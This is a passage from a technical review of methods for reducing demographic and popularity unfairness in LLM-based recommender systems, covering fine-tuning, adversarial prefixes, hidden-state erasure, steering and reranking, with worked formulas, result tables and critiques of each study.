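Fine-tuning can train a model to ignore demographic cues that can't be removed from its input. Xu and colleagues copied each training example several times, changing only the user's name and keeping the article or job the user had chosen as the correct answer. Because the correct answer is the same for "Sophie" and "Jack", the model can't lower its training loss by treating the two names differently.

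Using all 2,108 names would have multiplied the training data about two thousandfold, so the researchers chose a few for each group. They trained a small classifier to guess the group behind a name from the order in which the model ranked pairs of items, then selected names by the classifier's error. They write that they wanted names whose group is easy to infer, but the printed formula picks those with the largest error, which are the hardest, so anyone repeating the method should check which rule the code uses.

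They fine-tuned Llama 2 with this method and, for comparison, with four others. The table shows results for the top five positions in two of their four combinations of data and attribute. The unfairness score is the same one they used in their name experiments.

| Fine-tuning method | News, gender: unfairness | News, gender: NDCG | Jobs, race: unfairness | Jobs, race: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
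| On answers written by GPT-3.5 | 0.038 | 0.602 | 0.063 | 0.545 |
| Less weight on popular items | 0.041 | 0.611 | 0.027 | 0.669 |
| Copies with a stated gender or race | 0.050 | 0.602 | 0.024 | 0.679 |
| A trained fairness prompt | 0.028 | 0.596 | 0.046 | 0.540 |
| Copies with chosen names | 0.022 | 0.596 | 0.019 | 0.675 |

Chosen names gave the lowest unfairness in all eight of the researchers' comparisons, 1.5% to 20.6% lower than the next best method. Their accuracy was 0.5% to 4.4% below that of the most accurate competing method, which was also the second fairest on jobs but not on news. Copies with a stated gender did worst on news, so training a model to ignore a stated gender apparently does not train it to ignore gendered names such as "Sophie".

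The remaining unfairness of 0.022 is not negligible, since it means that NDCG on news still differed by about 0.044 between men's and women's names. The comparison also lacks a Llama 2 tuned for ranking without a fairness measure, so it doesn't show what is lost by adding one. Xu and colleagues trained and tested only on names, and it is risky to assume that the benefit extends to dialect or hobbies, because Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same race often push answers in opposite directions.

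### Training a prompt to hide the attribute

Hua and colleagues, who had found gender and age in P5's hidden states, also tried to hide them. Their system, UP5, leaves the model's weights alone and puts a short "prefix" in front of every request. The prefix consists of trained numbers in place of words. They train it against an opponent, a classifier that tries to read the attribute from the hidden states, using the loss

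$$L = L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{dis}}$$

The training loss is $L = L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{dis}}$, where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in recommending the right item, $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the classifier's error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the classifier's error. Training lowers $L$, so it favours a prefix that recommends well and confuses the classifier. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the recommendation error is 2.00 and the classifier's error is 0.30, for a loss of 1.70. A prefix that raises the recommendation error to 2.10 and the classifier's error to 0.69, the level of random guessing between two classes, lowers the loss to 1.41. The classifier is then retrained on the new hidden states, and the two steps repeat.

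The table compares P5 with and without the prefix on requests that include the user's history. The accuracy columns show how often the model put the right item first among about 100 candidates.

| Attribute hidden | Best AUC before | AUC after | Right item first, before | Right item first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (films) | 0.75 | 0.54 | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Age (films) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 30.3% | 31.2% |
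| Occupation (films) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Marital status (insurance) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 84.6% | 80.6% |

Hiding gender reduced the number of correct first choices by about an eighth. Hiding age or occupation did not appear to reduce accuracy, probably because the prefix also learns to recommend. Comparing it with a prefix trained only for accuracy would give a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost. The shortest prefix is about 0.08% of the size of P5, which has 110 million parameters. Another module can combine several prefixes, so each user could choose which attributes to hide. A larger $\lambda$ hides more but makes recommendations worse, and a longer prefix does the reverse.

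UP5 is built on P5, a small model that represents users and films as numbers, so its success is weak evidence that the method would work on a chat model that reads "I am a nurse". Miró López-Feliu and colleagues wanted to include UP5 in their comparison but could not run it, because the trained model files were missing and the public code no longer worked. Cui and colleagues criticise adversarial training as unstable and sensitive to its settings. Hua and colleagues tested whether a classifier could infer the attribute, but not whether a user's recommendation list stayed the same when the attribute changed.

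### Reweighting the training examples

Jiang and colleagues used training to correct exposure among items. BIGRec, their fine-tuned LLaMA, learns to predict the last item in each user's record from the items before it. If popular films are more common among these target items than in the earlier histories, the model learns an exaggerated preference for them. The remedy gives each group of items $G$ a weight

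$$W_G = \frac{\text{share of } G \text{ in the histories}}{\text{share of } G \text{ among the targets}}$$

and multiplies the training error for each example by the weight of its target's group. If popular films make up 60% of the histories and 75% of the targets, each counts for 0.8 of an example.

Reweighting slightly reduced popularity bias in the first recommendation. The average gap across popularity groups (MGU) fell from 10.4 to 9.9 points for films and from 4.1 to 3.7 for games. In lists of 20, the gap grew from 1.3 to 1.6 points for films and from 9.0 to 9.6 for games. Training can only influence the first title, because the model writes only that one. Accuracy hardly changed, but it was already low, with the right item among the first five only 3.5% of the time before reweighting.

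### Erasing the attribute from the hidden state

If a probe can find gender in a hidden state, linear algebra can remove what the probe found. A linear probe has a weight vector $w$, and its verdict depends only on how far the state $h$ points along $w$. Subtracting that part leaves

$$h^{*} = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the fraction is 10/25, or 0.4, so $h^{*}$ is $(0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's sum is now $3 \times 0.8 - 4 \times 0.6 = 0$, as it would be for any other state after this step, so this probe can no longer detect gender. A new probe may still detect it along another direction, so the procedure trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until new probes do little better than guessing.

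Cui and colleagues adapted this method for a recommender built on Llama 3.2 1B. They add 4,096 features, each the cosine of a random combination of the state's numbers, so that a linear probe can pick up non-linear traces. They then keep only the part of the resulting projection that applies to the original state. This part is not an exact projection in general, although they state that it is, so it can fail to remove some of the signal. As a safeguard, they measure leakage after each round of training and recompute the projection if leakage is too high.

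Fully erasing three attributes could remove a lot of useful information, so the researchers also insert a "gated adapter" after each attention block. One gate sets how strongly to apply each attribute's projection for the current user, and the other scales small trained corrections that restore information that helps predict the next film. The results below are for films, with the user's history in the prompt and 100 candidates to choose from. Leakage is measured by the Counterfactual Leakage Gap, in points.

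| Attributes erased | Leakage | Right film first | Right film in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 58.0% | 82.7% |
| Gender | 0.9 | 39.7% | 64.9% |
| Age | 0.6 | 38.2% | 65.1% |
| Occupation | 1.7 | 38.6% | 65.2% |
| All three | 0.17 | 56.1% | 81.7% |

Erasing one attribute lowers accuracy by about 19 points, but erasing all three lowers it by only 2. The most likely reason is that the single-attribute results use projection alone, while the combined result also uses the adapter, which the paper introduces for erasing several attributes. If so, projection alone removes a third of the recommender's accuracy, and the adapter restores most of it. The adapter is trained only for accuracy, so only the periodic leakage check stops it from reintroducing gender information.

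Cui and colleagues compare their system mainly with UP5, and theirs ranks the right film first far more often. But their UP5 figures come from P5, a much smaller model, so part of that lead is due to the difference in underlying models.

### When a cleaner hidden state gives a less stable list

Lu and colleagues tested whether erasing gender from a model's hidden states also removes its effect on the list, which Cui and colleagues did not check. They used steering, the editing of hidden states while the model runs. In two Qwen models, they removed the gender direction at the five layers where gender showed most clearly, then compared the states and the lists for "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man".

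| Model and data | Internal shift | Output shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.007 → 0.001 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.003 → 0.002 | 0.381 → 0.588 |

In the larger model, the difference between the hidden states shrank by a factor of 7.8, but the difference between the lists more than doubled. Lu and colleagues measured only three steering results. The other three rows in their table are labeled as estimates and assume the same 7.8-fold reduction, so they can't confirm the measured results.

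Lu and colleagues call this a paradox, but the steering may simply have damaged the model. A direction that separates women from men in a model's hidden states probably also helps to separate romances from thrillers, and a model that has lost some of its information about the user's taste will give less consistent lists for any two prompts. Removing a random direction of the same size would test this explanation, as would rewording the prompt while the steering is on. The comparison also leaves out how well the steered lists matched the users' genres.

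This result means that a leakage score near zero is no evidence that the recommended lists are fair. Someone has to run the adapter with "woman" and "man" in the prompt before claiming that it makes recommendations fair. Cui and colleagues' method may not fail in the same way, because they retrain their recommender after the erasure, while Lu and colleagues edited a finished model without retraining it.

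Lu and colleagues suggest better-worded prompts instead, which they credit with about 5% less output shift. I would be wary of that number.

 The reduction is the same 5% even in the rows marked as measured, which suggests that it is an assumption throughout.

### Reranking away from the group's favourites

Rearranging the finished list needs no access to the model. Gan and Dong ask for 30 titles, keep the first five in place, re-score the other 25 and return the top 20. The score for title $i$ and user $u$ is

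$$\text{score}(u,i) = \alpha_u\, r_i + (1-\alpha_u)\,\big[1 - \phi(i, g_u)\big]$$

Here $r_i$ is high for titles the model placed near the top, and $\phi(i, g_u)$ is the title's popularity within the user's group, from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha_u$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and is higher for users whose history contains many titles popular in their group, so the method changes their lists little.

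For a woman with a weight of 0.7, the title the model ranked tenth is very popular among women ($\phi = 0.8$), has an $r$ of 0.46 and scores 0.38. The title it ranked 25th, which few women have watched ($\phi = 0.1$), has an $r$ of 0.22 but scores 0.43, so it moves above the other title.

Averaged over two data sets and three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, reranking cut SliceShift, the lean towards the group's typical items, from 0.061 to 0.023. Drift fell from 0.583 to 0.542, close to the 0.530 that harmless rewording produces. Penalising titles for their popularity among all users instead raised SliceShift to 0.065 and made lists less likely to contain anything the user liked.

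Average NDCG fell slightly, from 0.496 to 0.487, but results varied widely. NDCG rose in two of the six settings and fell in four, by about 10% for GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3-8B on songs. These scores count only liked items among the 30 titles the model proposed, so a good film that the model never proposed doesn't lower the score, even though it can't be recommended.

Reranking requires each user's demographic group, and a platform that has this information usually put the cue in the prompt itself, so it could delete the cue instead. Gan and Dong don't report how accurate the lists were without the cue, so their results don't show that reranking works better than deletion. Reranking makes more sense where users state their own gender or age in a message.

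### Reranking for exposure

Jiang and colleagues rerank to correct item-side unfairness. BIGRec orders the catalogue by each title's distance $D_i$ from the title the model wrote. The researchers measure how far each group of items is over- or under-recommended on a validation set, scale the result to a penalty $\hat{U}_i$ between −1 and 1, and adjust the distance:

$$\tilde{D}_i = \frac{D_i}{(1-\hat{U}_i)^{\alpha}}$$

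With $\alpha$ at 0.1, an over-recommended film with a penalty of 0.5 moves about 7% further away, and an under-recommended film with a penalty of −0.5 moves about 4% closer. The formula as printed fails at a penalty of exactly 1, because the divisor is zero and the film drops out of every list. The scaling can produce a penalty of 1 for the most over-recommended group, so the penalty needs to be capped below 1.

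For games, the popularity gap (MGU) fell from 5.9 to 1.8 points in lists of five and from 9.0 to 3.8 in lists of 20. For films, the gap barely changed in lists of 20 and grew slightly in lists of five. The gap for the top recommendation did not improve on either data set. Accuracy stayed within about 3% of its original level on both data sets.

The gain for games went largely to popular titles. BIGRec's longer lists had given these titles a smaller share than they had in users' past choices, and the remedy moves every group back towards its past share. A platform that wants to help small studios would need a different baseline, and would probably lose more accuracy.

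### What each method needs

A company that rents a model through an online service can't use the methods that touch weights or hidden states.

| Method | Access to the model | Users' demographic data | Fairness it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the attribute | Prompt | Not needed | User-side, counterfactual, for stated cues only |
| Fairness instructions (Rotar and colleagues) | Prompt, so users can add them too | Not needed | User-side, between groups |
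| FACTER (Fayyazi and colleagues) | Prompt and output | Needed throughout | User-side, counterfactual |
| Training on chosen names (Xu and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Not needed, only names with known groups | User-side, counterfactual, scored by equal accuracy between groups |
| Trained prefix, UP5 (Hua and colleagues) | Weights, which stay fixed | Needed for training | User-side, counterfactual, scored by probes |
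| Reweighting examples (Jiang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Not needed, only item groups | Item-side, between groups |
| Projection and gated adapter (Cui and colleagues) | Hidden states and fine-tuning | Needed for training | User-side, counterfactual, scored by probes |
| Steering (Lu and colleagues) | Hidden states | Not needed, since the prompts state the identity | User-side, counterfactual |
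| Reranking away from group favourites (Gan and Dong) | Output, with spare titles | Needed throughout | User-side, counterfactual, for stated cues |
| Reranking for exposure (Jiang and colleagues) | Output, with a distance for each title | Not needed, only item groups | Item-side, between groups |
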